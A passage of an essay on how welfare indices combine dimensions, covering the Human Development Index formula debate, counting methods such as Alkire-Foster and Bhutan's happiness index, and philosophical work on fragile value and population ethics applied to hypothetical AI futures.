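UNDP wrote in its 2005 report that gains in income or education could not make up for losses linked to life expectancy. Decancq and Lugo point out that UNDP's own index allowed such gains to offset those losses, because it was an arithmetic mean. In 2010 UNDP switched to the geometric mean.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), two members of the Human Development Report Office, explain in *Measuring Wellbeing* that they wanted a compromise between full compensation across dimensions and none. People can sometimes use resources from one area to make up for a disadvantage in another, as when a person with impaired speech buys an electronic device to communicate, but a school place is of little use to someone who is starving.

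Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs that the new formula produced. Under an equally weighted geometric mean, a small percentage loss in one dimension's score takes an equal percentage gain in another to offset. One more year of life raises the health score by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20), where *L* is life expectancy. One more dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1/(*Y* ln(*Y*/163)), where *Y* is income per head and $163 was the minimum income in 2010. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the income that counts for as much as a year of life:

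$$\text{value of a year} = \frac{Y \,\ln(Y/163)}{L - 20}$$

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) estimates that the index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at $0.51, because income there was $176 per head and life expectancy was about 47 years. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The paper puts the value of a year at $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries, more than 17,000 times the figure for Zimbabwe.

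Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at UNDP's report office, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so it puts no price on life. Extra income does little for capabilities in a rich country, so a year of life there looks very expensive in dollars. He also thinks a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should give health a higher priority than before, which the old formula could not reflect.

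Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that anyone who defends imperfect substitution cannot dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant, because the degree of substitution describes a trade-off. He also denied that the treatment of income explained the whole gap between countries in the value of a year of life, and the formula is consistent with this. With an arithmetic mean and income still on a logarithmic scale, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or roughly $18 in Zimbabwe. The gap between the richest country and the poorest would then have been 460 to 1, the same as the gap in their incomes. The geometric mean multiplied that gap by 37.

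Much of that extra factor comes from the lower goalpost. Zimbabwe's income was $13 above the minimum, so 50 cents raised its income score by almost 4%. With the current minimum of $100 and no adjustment for prices, the same year of life would have been worth about $3.70. For India in 2025, with an income of $10,332 per head and a life expectancy of 72.5 years, an extra year of life is worth about $910, or 9% of income, under the current goalposts.

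Sudhir Anand, who worked on the original index with Amartya Sen, wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean. His main argument, in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018), is ethical. He holds that a year of life should count the same everywhere, whereas the geometric mean makes an extra year count for less where people are poor or have little schooling. He also shows that the geometric mean can hide progress. A country that scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income has an index of 0, even if its health score rises to 0.8. Zimbabwe's score was not quite 0, but he cites a calculation that its life expectancy would have had to reach 154 years for its index to match that of the next country up, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

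The same objection applies to the invented example. Under the geometric mean, a small loss of health lowers the score of Shared abundance more than twice as much as it lowers the score of Comfort without freedom. People who have no say over their lives suffer as much from an illness as anyone else, so it is hard to see why their health should count for less. A defender could reply that the index is meant for ranking whole societies, not for deciding whom to treat first. But UNDP wants governments to use its index to question their policies, and an index of AI futures would have a similar purpose.

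In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Ravallion argues that a different formula could have avoided most of these problems while still limiting compensation. He favours an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. This index ranks societies in the same order as a power mean with that exponent as β. With an exponent of 0.5, today's world scores slightly higher than Comfort without freedom, and a zero in one dimension does not reduce the whole index to zero.

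But Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs while the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. Both can be true because trade-offs concern small changes from a country's current position, whereas rankings compare countries that may be far apart. He proposes removing the assumptions responsible for each problem and asking the public which trade-offs it would accept. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the competing methods agree considerably on present-day country rankings. In the invented example, however, the choice of formula moves today's world from last place to second, because the futures are much more lopsided than real countries.

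### Which formulas survive a change of units

Another reason Klugman and Kovacevic give for using the geometric mean is that its rankings do not depend on the scale of each variable. In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) worked out in general which formulas have this property.

In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch uses Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985 to show that changing a variable's units can change whether an arithmetic mean rises or falls. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. But phosphorus can also be measured as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. The phosphorus figures then become 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650.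 The geometric mean falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 and from 801.6 to 787.4, because multiplying one variable by ten multiplies both years' results by the same amount.

The general result depends on which parts of the index its builder could change without changing the facts. It assumes that the ranking has no sudden jumps, that improving a dimension raises a society's score, and that the trade-off between two dimensions does not depend on a third.

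| What the builder could equally well change | Formulas that always keep the same ranking |
|---|---|
| The unit of each dimension separately, with a fixed zero (for example, weights in pounds or kilograms) | Geometric mean |
| One unit shared by all dimensions, with a fixed zero | Any power mean |
| One shared unit, and the zero of each dimension separately | Arithmetic mean |
| Both the unit and the zero of each dimension separately (for example, temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit) | None |

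In the last case, even if the builder accepts that some improvements leave the score unchanged, the only consistent ranking follows one dimension and ignores all the others.

Freedom has no natural zero, unlike income and years of schooling. An index builder might first set 0 for freedom at the harshest dictatorship on record, then decide that automated surveillance could make life much less free, and lower the zero by a quarter of the scale's length. The freedom score then rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for today's world and from 0.05 to 0.24 for Comfort without freedom. The geometric means become 0.57 and 0.59, so today's world drops from first to second of the two, although neither society has changed.

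Normalising the scores does not remove this problem, because choosing the goalposts also sets the unit and zero. The problem matters less if the goalposts have a meaning. If 0 is the least freedom anyone could have and 1 is as much as anyone could reasonably want, the builder can no longer move them at will, and can use any power mean. Where 0 belongs is then a question of values, which the builder should settle before looking at the ranking.

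### Floors and counting methods

With scores capped at 1, a geometric mean stops a society from making up for a terrible failure, as is often claimed, but only when the failing score is below a certain level. A future that scores 1 on abundance, health and purpose has a geometric mean equal to the fourth root of its freedom score, so it beats today's world whenever freedom is above 0.09. Below 0.09, it can't come out ahead, because its other scores are already at the maximum. The formula therefore sets a floor for freedom, though few people would choose 0.09 if asked. The arithmetic mean sets no floor here, since the same future would score 0.75 with no freedom and still beat today's world.

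The minimum prevents compensation completely, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A society with 0.06 on every dimension, where people are destitute, sick and aimless as well as unfree, would rank above Comfort without freedom.

A builder can instead set the floors openly. If every dimension must reach 0.3, both Plenty without purpose and Comfort without freedom fail, whatever their other scores. If the floor is 0.1, only Comfort without freedom fails. An explicit floor is easy to understand and debate, but it can make a small difference in scores decisive. With a floor of 0.3, a purpose score of 0.29 fails and 0.31 passes, even though no forecast of a future society is precise enough to distinguish the two.

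Counting methods apply thresholds to people instead of whole societies. Sabina Alkire and James Foster published the most widely used one in 2011. It has four steps:

1. For each indicator, set a cutoff below which a person counts as deprived.
2. For each person, add up the weights of the indicators on which she is deprived.
3. Count her as poor if the total reaches a second cutoff, *k*.
4. Multiply *H*, the share of people who are poor, by *A*, the average total among the poor:

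$$M_0 = H \times A$$

If a fifth of the population is poor and poor people are deprived in half of the weighted indicators on average, *M*<sub>0</sub> is 0.10. It rises when more people become poor or when poor people become deprived in more ways. Doing far better than the cutoff on one indicator does not lower *M*<sub>0</sub> any further, so wealth cannot make up for illness.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten indicators of health, education and living standards, and with *k* set at one third. The 2025 edition, by UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, classed 1.1 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 109 countries as poor.

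Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index applies the method to a much wider idea of a good life. It covers nine equally weighted domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture, good governance, community, ecology and living standards. Each of its 33 indicators has a level that counts as sufficient. People count as happy if they reach sufficiency in at least 66% of the weighted indicators, and the index is

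$$\text{GNH} = 1 - H_n A_n$$

where *H<sub>n</sub>* is the share of people who are not yet happy and *A<sub>n</sub>* is the average share of weighted indicators in which they fall short. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies surveyed about 11,000 people in 2022 and found that 48.1% were happy. The other 51.9% fell short in about 42% of the weighted indicators, which gives an index of 0.781, up from 0.743 in 2010.

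Bhutan's method limits compensation between domains but makes no single domain essential, since people can fall short in any three of the nine and still count as happy. If everyone in an AI-run society had enough of everything except good governance, nobody would fall below the 66% line, and the index would be 1, its maximum. An index builder who considers freedom indispensable would have to count anyone who lacks it as not yet happy, however well they do in the other domains. Where such a floor belongs in decisions that AI systems make is covered in the section on using an index to steer AI.

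### Who is badly off, and in how many ways

Alkire and Foster's method combines the dimensions for each person before combining results across people. The Human Development Index first averages each dimension over the population, which loses information about whether deprivations fall on the same people or on different ones.

Suppose Shared abundance has ten inhabitants, who each score 0 or 1 on each dimension. The averages of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 mean that one person lacks abundance, one lacks health, two lack purpose and two lack freedom. In an overlapping version, one person lacks all four and another lacks purpose and freedom. In a spread-out version, six people each lack one of the four.

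| | Overlapping | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for abundance, health, purpose and freedom | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Mean of these averages | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Number of people who lack something | 2 | 6 |
| Lowest mean score of any person | 0 | 0.75 |
| *M*<sub>0</sub>, with *k* at one third | 0.15 | 0 |

Any index calculated from the four averages gives the two versions the same score. A dashboard of averages is also the same for both, and Decancq and Lugo point out that item-by-item reporting has this limitation in general.

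UNDP's inequality-adjusted index does not solve this problem, because each dimension has the same distribution in both versions. The index takes geometric means over both people and dimensions, so the order in which they are taken does not affect the result. UNDP would also struggle to measure the overlap, because its data on life expectancy, schooling and income come from different sources, as Klugman and Kovacevic note.

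Most people would probably consider the overlapping version worse, because one inhabitant has nothing at all. But it leaves eight people with everything, compared with four in the spread-out version. The cutoff *k* determines how much the overlap counts. If *k* is one quarter, a single deprivation makes a person count as poor. *M*<sub>0</sub> is then 0.15 in both versions, and the share of poor people is higher in the spread-out one.

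Descriptions of AI futures usually give averages or describe a typical life, which is not enough to tell these cases apart. A scenario writer who wants to use a counting method therefore has to describe several kinds of life in the same society, from the best to the worst, and estimate how many people live each one. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose political influence when the economy no longer needs them, the same people may often lose both their income and their influence.

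### The case for keeping the scores apart

All these choices are a reason to doubt that a single number is worth having. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls a composite a "mashup index" when its builder is free to choose almost everything because no theory determines which variables or weights to use. His examples include the Human Development Index and *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the "World's Best Countries". He could not tell what being the best country was supposed to mean in that ranking.

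Ravallion contrasts the rankings from mashup indices with GDP, which also adds up very different things. GDP uses market prices as weights, and economists have a theory of when those prices are appropriate and how to correct them when they are not. Health, purpose and freedom have no comparable prices. Ravallion therefore doubts that mashup indices add much to a dashboard of separate indicators, and he asks their builders at least to publish the trade-offs their indices imply and test how robust the rankings are.

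For AI futures, a dashboard also still shows the 0.05 score for freedom in "Comfort without freedom". People can keep using it if they later change their minds about the weights or the formula, whereas a published index is of little use to someone who rejects either.

Whether anyone needs an index depends on what they are willing to give up. Welsch describes an extreme view of sustainability on which no natural or man-made asset may ever decline. People who hold this view can check each asset separately, without combining them. The equivalent for quality of life would be to accept only futures that are at least as good as today's world on every dimension. Shared abundance passes this test, and the other two inhabited futures fail. But people may have to choose between two futures that both pass or both fail, and the test cannot rank them.

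A government that trades one dimension for another is weighing them, whether or not it publishes an index. If it gives up 0.10 of health for 0.05 of freedom, it has treated freedom as at least twice as important per point. If it doesn't state that rate, its decisions can contradict each other. Suppose one ministry makes that trade and another then gives up 0.05 of freedom for 0.05 of health. Freedom is back where it started, but health is 0.05 lower. Either decision might look reasonable on a dashboard, and only comparing the two rates reveals the mistake.

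This argument supports consistent trade-offs more than a single published score. A government could keep the dashboard and state how much health it would give up for a given gain in freedom, along with any minimum levels it would not go below. Welsch suggests that when people cannot agree on a formula, they calculate many indices with different scales and formulas and report how many show an improvement. That keeps the disagreement visible, although someone still has to decide which formulas to include.

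## When value is the product of many factors

An index builder can also multiply the scores without taking the root that makes a geometric mean. With equal weights, societies keep the same ranking but their index values fall sharply. Shared abundance, which has no score below 0.8, has a geometric mean of 0.85 but a product of 0.52, a loss of almost half of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a product of this kind to argue that a rich, free and happy future could still fall far short of what humanity might have achieved.

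### How good is a great future?

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure every future against the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

To give these percentages a meaning, they set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. They then place any other future by comparing it with a gamble:

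$$v(F) = p \iff F \sim \big(p\,B,\ (1-p)\,E\big)$$

One way to value a future is to compare it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If a guarantee of that future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, so it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The method works only for moral views on which any two gambles can be compared, and some reasonable views don't meet this condition. Someone can also judge a gamble to be better and still think it wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

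Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would probably call this world close to ideal. If it is not mostly great, we should prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guarantee of this world. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems bizarre but conclude that it is probably right.

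### Flaws that people might not notice

Their first argument comes from history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of farm animals in misery every year. Environmentalists, socialists, religious conservatives and opponents of abortion would each name a different catastrophe, but all can say the present world has lost much of its potential value.

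A common-sense utopia could have hidden flaws too:

- It may be too small. If additional happy lives make the world better, a society confined to one solar system achieves almost nothing compared with one that fills a galaxy.
- People may treat digital minds as property. Or they may give them full voting rights and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
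- Whoever reaches other star systems first may claim them, and a few owners could end up with nearly all the resources humanity will ever have.
- A liberal society may ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs.
- The first generation with the power to fix its values permanently may do so before it has thought them through.

The people living in such a society might be content with all of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that there is often no safe option, because a decision that avoids disaster on one moral view is disastrous on another. Because moral views conflict in this way, the items on the list cannot all be flaws at once. For example, a future cannot be both too small and too large. The list is therefore better evidence that we don't know what the best future is than that any particular future is bad.

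### The product model

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how a single flaw could do so much damage. The value of the future is the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_N$$

In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021, because multiplying by 0.03 removes 97% of the value that the product of the other five would have had. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its expected value is about 0.03, and a future that beats three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034.

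The chance of a high product can be worked out exactly. With two factors, every pair of scores is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The product exceeds one half only in the corner above the curve *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> = ½, which has an area of (1 − ln 2)/2, or about 0.15. For *N* factors, the chance is

$$P\left(V > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{(\ln 2)^k}{k!}$$

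The table illustrates this arithmetic and is not a forecast. In its last column, all the factors get the same random score instead of independent ones.

| Number of factors | Chance that the average exceeds 0.5 | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5, independent factors | Chance that the product exceeds 0.5, identical factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 50% | 3.3% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.6% | 16% |
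| 5 | 50% | 0.08% | 13% |

These figures understate the chance of a mostly-great future, which needs only half the value of the best feasible future, not half of a perfect score. With five independent factors, the best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.32. The chance of that is about 0.6%, still very low but higher than 0.08%.

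Before the product model was proposed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could leave the future almost worthless. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but no dislike of repetition, might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky claimed only that some losses would be this destructive, whereas in the product model a score near zero on any factor destroys nearly all the value.

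### Are the factors independent, and should we multiply them?

Good institutions probably raise several factors together. Courts and a free press protect people's freedom and help expose failures in health care or the mistreatment of a minority. A society that reflected carefully on its values might make better decisions about digital minds, population and space. As the last column of the table shows, with five factors the chance of a product above one half rises from 0.08% if the scores are completely independent to 13% if they are identical. The real relationship is probably somewhere between, though factors can also conflict, as when a government restricts freedom to prevent disasters.

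Even 13% is far below 50%, so the pessimistic result depends more on multiplication than on independence. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with two analogies. The first is personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as if it were the product of many factors, and people who do well on all of them are hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. The second is someone whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression. Her well-being might be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone with an exceptionally good life.

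The second analogy supports the idea that factors depend on each other, but not values close to zero. A typical life is far from worthless, and few people living one would trade it for a 3% chance of the best possible life and a 97% chance of death. The invented example has the same problem. If a perfect score is the best feasible future, the product gives today's world a value of 0.09, so a 10% chance of perfection and a 90% chance of extinction would be better than keeping the world as it is.

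Using the geometric mean of the factors instead of their product would avoid this result without changing the ranking of futures. With five independent factors, the geometric mean exceeds one half about 27% of the time. Choosing between the two measures therefore means judging which gambles against extinction are worth taking, and the ranking isn't enough to decide that.

The result also depends on the range of each factor. A score of zero on one factor makes the whole future no better than extinction, so anyone who multiplies assumes that a world of happy, free but identical people could be worth nothing. If the worst realistic score on each factor were 0.5, the chance of a product above one half would rise from 0.08% to 2.4%. If it were 0.9, the product of five factors could never fall below 0.59.

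Double counting distorts a product as well as an average. If a builder splits abundance into goods and services, and Shared abundance gets 0.9 on both, its product drops from 0.52 to 0.47 and Shared abundance no longer counts as mostly great. Because the result depends on how the builder divides the factors, the model can illustrate fragile value but can't show that value is fragile.

### Which moral views are easy to satisfy

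Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that does not rely on multiplication. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best one, and "fussy" if very few do. They then ask how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls.

| How value works | What a mostly-great future requires | Type of view |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Most reachable galaxies, used in almost the best possible way | Fussy |
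| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | In practice the same, because humanity's share of the universe is tiny | Fussy |
| The value humanity adds has a low limit, and good and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy |
| The value humanity adds has a low limit, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | A clear surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

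On the first view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. It would also have to use its resources extremely well, since the best experiences may be many times better than good ones.

The last two views differ only in whether they apply the limit before or after subtracting bad from good. Suppose the limit is the function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), which rises towards 1. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 of good and none of bad. If we apply *f* to good and bad separately and then subtract, the first future scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.83. If we subtract first, the first future scores *f*(9) = 0.90, which is higher than the second's 0.83.

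Separate counting has extreme results on a large scale. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star already reaches half of the upper limit, and that the same amount of bad does equal harm. A civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars would then fail to be mostly great if one star's worth of its resources went to something bad. Subtracting first avoids this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it lets tiny changes determine how good a future is. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out the good elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

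They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. The first view has an implication that is hard to accept, though. Someone who holds it must prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader may be more certain that this preference is wrong than that any premise leading to it is right. The survey also leaves out views on which some futures can't be compared, and they grant that this is a substantial assumption.

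Someone unsure which view is correct could average them, but only on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill take three views that value a common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each. If all three are equally likely to be correct, the average is 0.53. Fixing the scale at extinction and the best feasible future is arbitrary, though, and other methods give the first view much more influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, to a bolder one with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is better under some scales and the bolder one under others, so choosing goalposts is as hard for moral theories as for life expectancy and income.

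### Would people aim at the best future?

These odds all assume that nobody is trying especially hard to reach the best outcome. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The sequel, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), considers whether future people would aim for the best outcome in the same way. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

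One hope is that most people would come to agree on what is good and want to pursue it. Today's broad agreement about goods such as health and wealth is weak evidence for this, since it may not last once those goods are no longer scarce. Better reflection with the help of AI might not lead people to agree. If there are objective moral truths, they may strike most people as alien, and people may not want to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions to end up with the same values. Greater wealth may not make people altruistic enough either. The essay estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income they could earn from their fortunes without touching the principal.

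Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. This requires some people with the right values to have bargaining power, and it fails if an early government or company has already fixed how everyone may use space.

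MacAskill once thought that a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1% of the possible value on average. Partly because of these arguments, he now estimates 5% to 10%. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses similar numbers to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 percentage points of expected value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points (0.8 × 0.9). This compares only the sizes of the two problems, and he thinks improving surviving futures is probably harder. Someone who considers common-sense utopia nearly ideal would start from a much higher figure than 10%.

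### Saturationism

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill's draft of an idea he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes a moral view that makes diversity part of the value of a future. It starts by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but most standard theories favour Homogeneity. Making everyone in Variety as well off as its best-off person would improve that world and give it exactly the same levels of well-being as Homogeneity. Anyone who judges a world only by how well off its members are must therefore rank Homogeneity above the original Variety.

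Saturationism avoids this by reducing the value of near-duplicates. MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. Each further experience of the same kind brightens the spot by less, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

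The function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) also illustrates this. Ten units of well-being from one kind of experience give a value of 0.91. Nine units split equally between two very different kinds give 0.82 each, or 1.64 together, so the more varied world is better despite having less total well-being. In MacAskill's version, value approaches its limit much more slowly, so a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first.

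The value here is a sum over kinds of experience, not a product, yet the best future is still hard to reach. MacAskill explains in reply to comments on the draft that a future full of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were broadly human and most of the wheel stayed dark. He connects this with Yudkowsky's example of endless repetition. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, had replied to Yudkowsky that specifying something better does not seem very hard. Under saturationism, avoiding repetition would be only a small part of reaching the best future.

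The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, but points out that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake faces the same objection. He adds that most people would choose a long life of varied joys over endless repeats of their best moment, even if they could never get bored. This analogy is less convincing for separate people, because one person enjoys all the moments of a varied life, but nobody lives all the lives in a varied world. MacAskill does not claim that anyone should fully believe the view, and he says its treatment of very bad worlds is hard to accept.

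### Can anyone score value in advance?

*Optimization and its Discontents* is a broader attack on saturationism from the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists building AI for human flourishing. It agrees that a varied future is better than one full of copies, but denies that variety is valuable in itself. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it treats variety as the condition in which people find out what is worth wanting. Mill thought nobody could work out the good life by theorising alone, so people need the freedom to try "experiments in living". The institute adds Karl Popper's argument that we cannot know today what people will only learn tomorrow, so a theorist who maps and scores every possible experience is guessing at discoveries that nobody has made.

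The criticism is right that MacAskill chose the map's structure to produce a theory with attractive results. He says so himself, and he leaves open whether the map rests on any independent notion of similarity. The same criticism applies to an index builder who picks dimensions and formulas until the ranking looks right.

But the Cosmos Institute also says that some futures are much better than others, which requires some standard. And MacAskill does not want people to choose one ideal now. In *Better Futures*, he writes that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions through careful reflection.

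An index builder could similarly score the conditions people need to discover better ways of living, such as freedom to disagree, to live differently and to reverse earlier decisions. A comfortable society without freedom would score very badly on such an index, however happy its people were. The builder would still have to decide how much health or abundance to give up for better conditions for discovery, before anyone knew what people would discover.

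## Extinction, population size and whose lives count

None of the formulas so far accounts for population size. A future with a hundred inhabitants and one with ten billion get the same score if their averages are the same, and a future with no inhabitants gets no score at all.

### Why an average misses extinction

Average quality of life is the total divided by the number of people. If nobody is alive, both are zero and the average is undefined. The index's designer could assign extinction a score of 0, but nothing in the formula justifies choosing 0 rather than 0.3 or −1.

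The average can also stay high, or even rise, as a society approaches extinction. Suppose today's 8 billion people have an average score of 0.55. A catastrophe kills nine in ten of them, and the 0.8 billion survivors, who now have far more land and machinery each, eventually reach 0.85. The index has risen by more than half because it excludes the dead. If only ten people had survived and lived equally well, the score would still be 0.85.

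Some indicators would reflect the deaths only briefly. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from a single year's death rates, so it would collapse in the year of the catastrophe and recover as soon as death rates did. Income per head might not fall at all. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) mention a 2005 study of the AIDS epidemic in South Africa that examined the survivors' education and consumption but did not quantify the losses from death. In an earlier version of the paper, they observe that a catastrophe killing 20% of a country's people would be a profound tragedy even if consumption per person stayed the same.

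### Adding up people and time

The obvious remedy is to multiply quality of life by the number of people. Adhami and colleagues do this for economic growth. They take welfare in a given year to be *N* × *u*(*c*), where *N* is the population and *u*(*c*) is the value a person gets from consumption *c*, with death set at zero. Measured in units of consumption, welfare then grows at the rate

$$v(c)\, g_N + g_c$$

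where *g<sub>N</sub>* is population growth, *g<sub>c</sub>* is growth in consumption per person, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006 they estimate *v* at 4.87, so 1% more people counts for almost as much as 5% more consumption each.

This changes which countries seem to have done well. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. On the combined measure, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile of 101 countries to the 88th, and Japan falls to the 32nd. The weakest part of the method is its estimate of *v*, which comes from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. Adhami and colleagues assume that a year of life is worth as much to someone who might never have been born as to a worker who might die, which wage data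 can't test.

To judge a whole future, one also has to add up over time. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, uses the sum

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(t)\, N(t)\, Q(t)$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability that civilisation survives to period *t*, *N*(*t*) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and *Q*(*t*) is the average value of their lives. A quality-of-life index estimates only *Q*.

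The other two factors can easily matter more. If the risk of extinction is the same every century, civilisation can expect to last another 99 centuries at a risk of 1%, nine at 10% and one at 50%. Suppose two societies have equal and constant populations. One stays like today's world, with an index score of 0.55, and faces a 1% risk per century, so its expected value is 0.55 × 99, or about 54. The other reaches Shared abundance, with a score of 0.85, but faces a 10% risk, so its expected value is 0.85 × 9, or about 8. The society with the better index score has about a seventh of the expected value.

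Cutting this century's risk is not always worth a great deal. Sittler credits the philosopher Toby Ord with observing that if the risk is the same every century, halving it in this one adds only half a century to civilisation's expected duration, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. When the risk is high, civilisation will probably end in a later century anyway, and when it is low, there is little risk to remove. The benefit is larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell from 10% to 0.1% per century after a thousand years, halving it this century would add almost 20 centuries.

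In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord presents the same idea as a graph. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is the value of humanity at each moment, *v*(*t*). The value of the future is the area under the curve up to the end of humanity at time *τ*:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\, dt = \bar{v}\, \tau$$

Extinction cuts the curve off, and improving quality of life raises it. Because the area under the curve is its average height times its length, a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as valuable if the average height stays the same. Ord notes that the height could stand for total happiness minus suffering, or for average well-being at each moment. It could not stand for an average over everyone who will ever live, because that average cannot be split into separate contributions from each moment. He also warns that the graph covers only value, so it leaves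 out duties such as not violating someone's rights.

### Views in population ethics

Population ethics studies how to combine the number of people and their quality of life into a single height. The table applies the main views to one year of the catastrophe described above. It treats 0 on the index as the point where a life has no value.

| View | 8 billion at 0.55 | 0.8 billion at 0.85 | Why extinction would be bad |
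|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's well-being | 4.4 billion | 0.68 billion | All later good lives are lost |
| Average: divide the total by the number of people | 0.55 | 0.85 | No answer without a further rule |
| Critical-level, with the level at 0.6: count only what each life has above 0.6, and subtract any shortfall | −0.4 billion | 0.2 billion | Only if later lives would exceed 0.6 on average |
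| Person-affecting: count gains and losses to particular people | Depends on what happens to whom | Depends on what happens to whom | It harms the people alive at the time |

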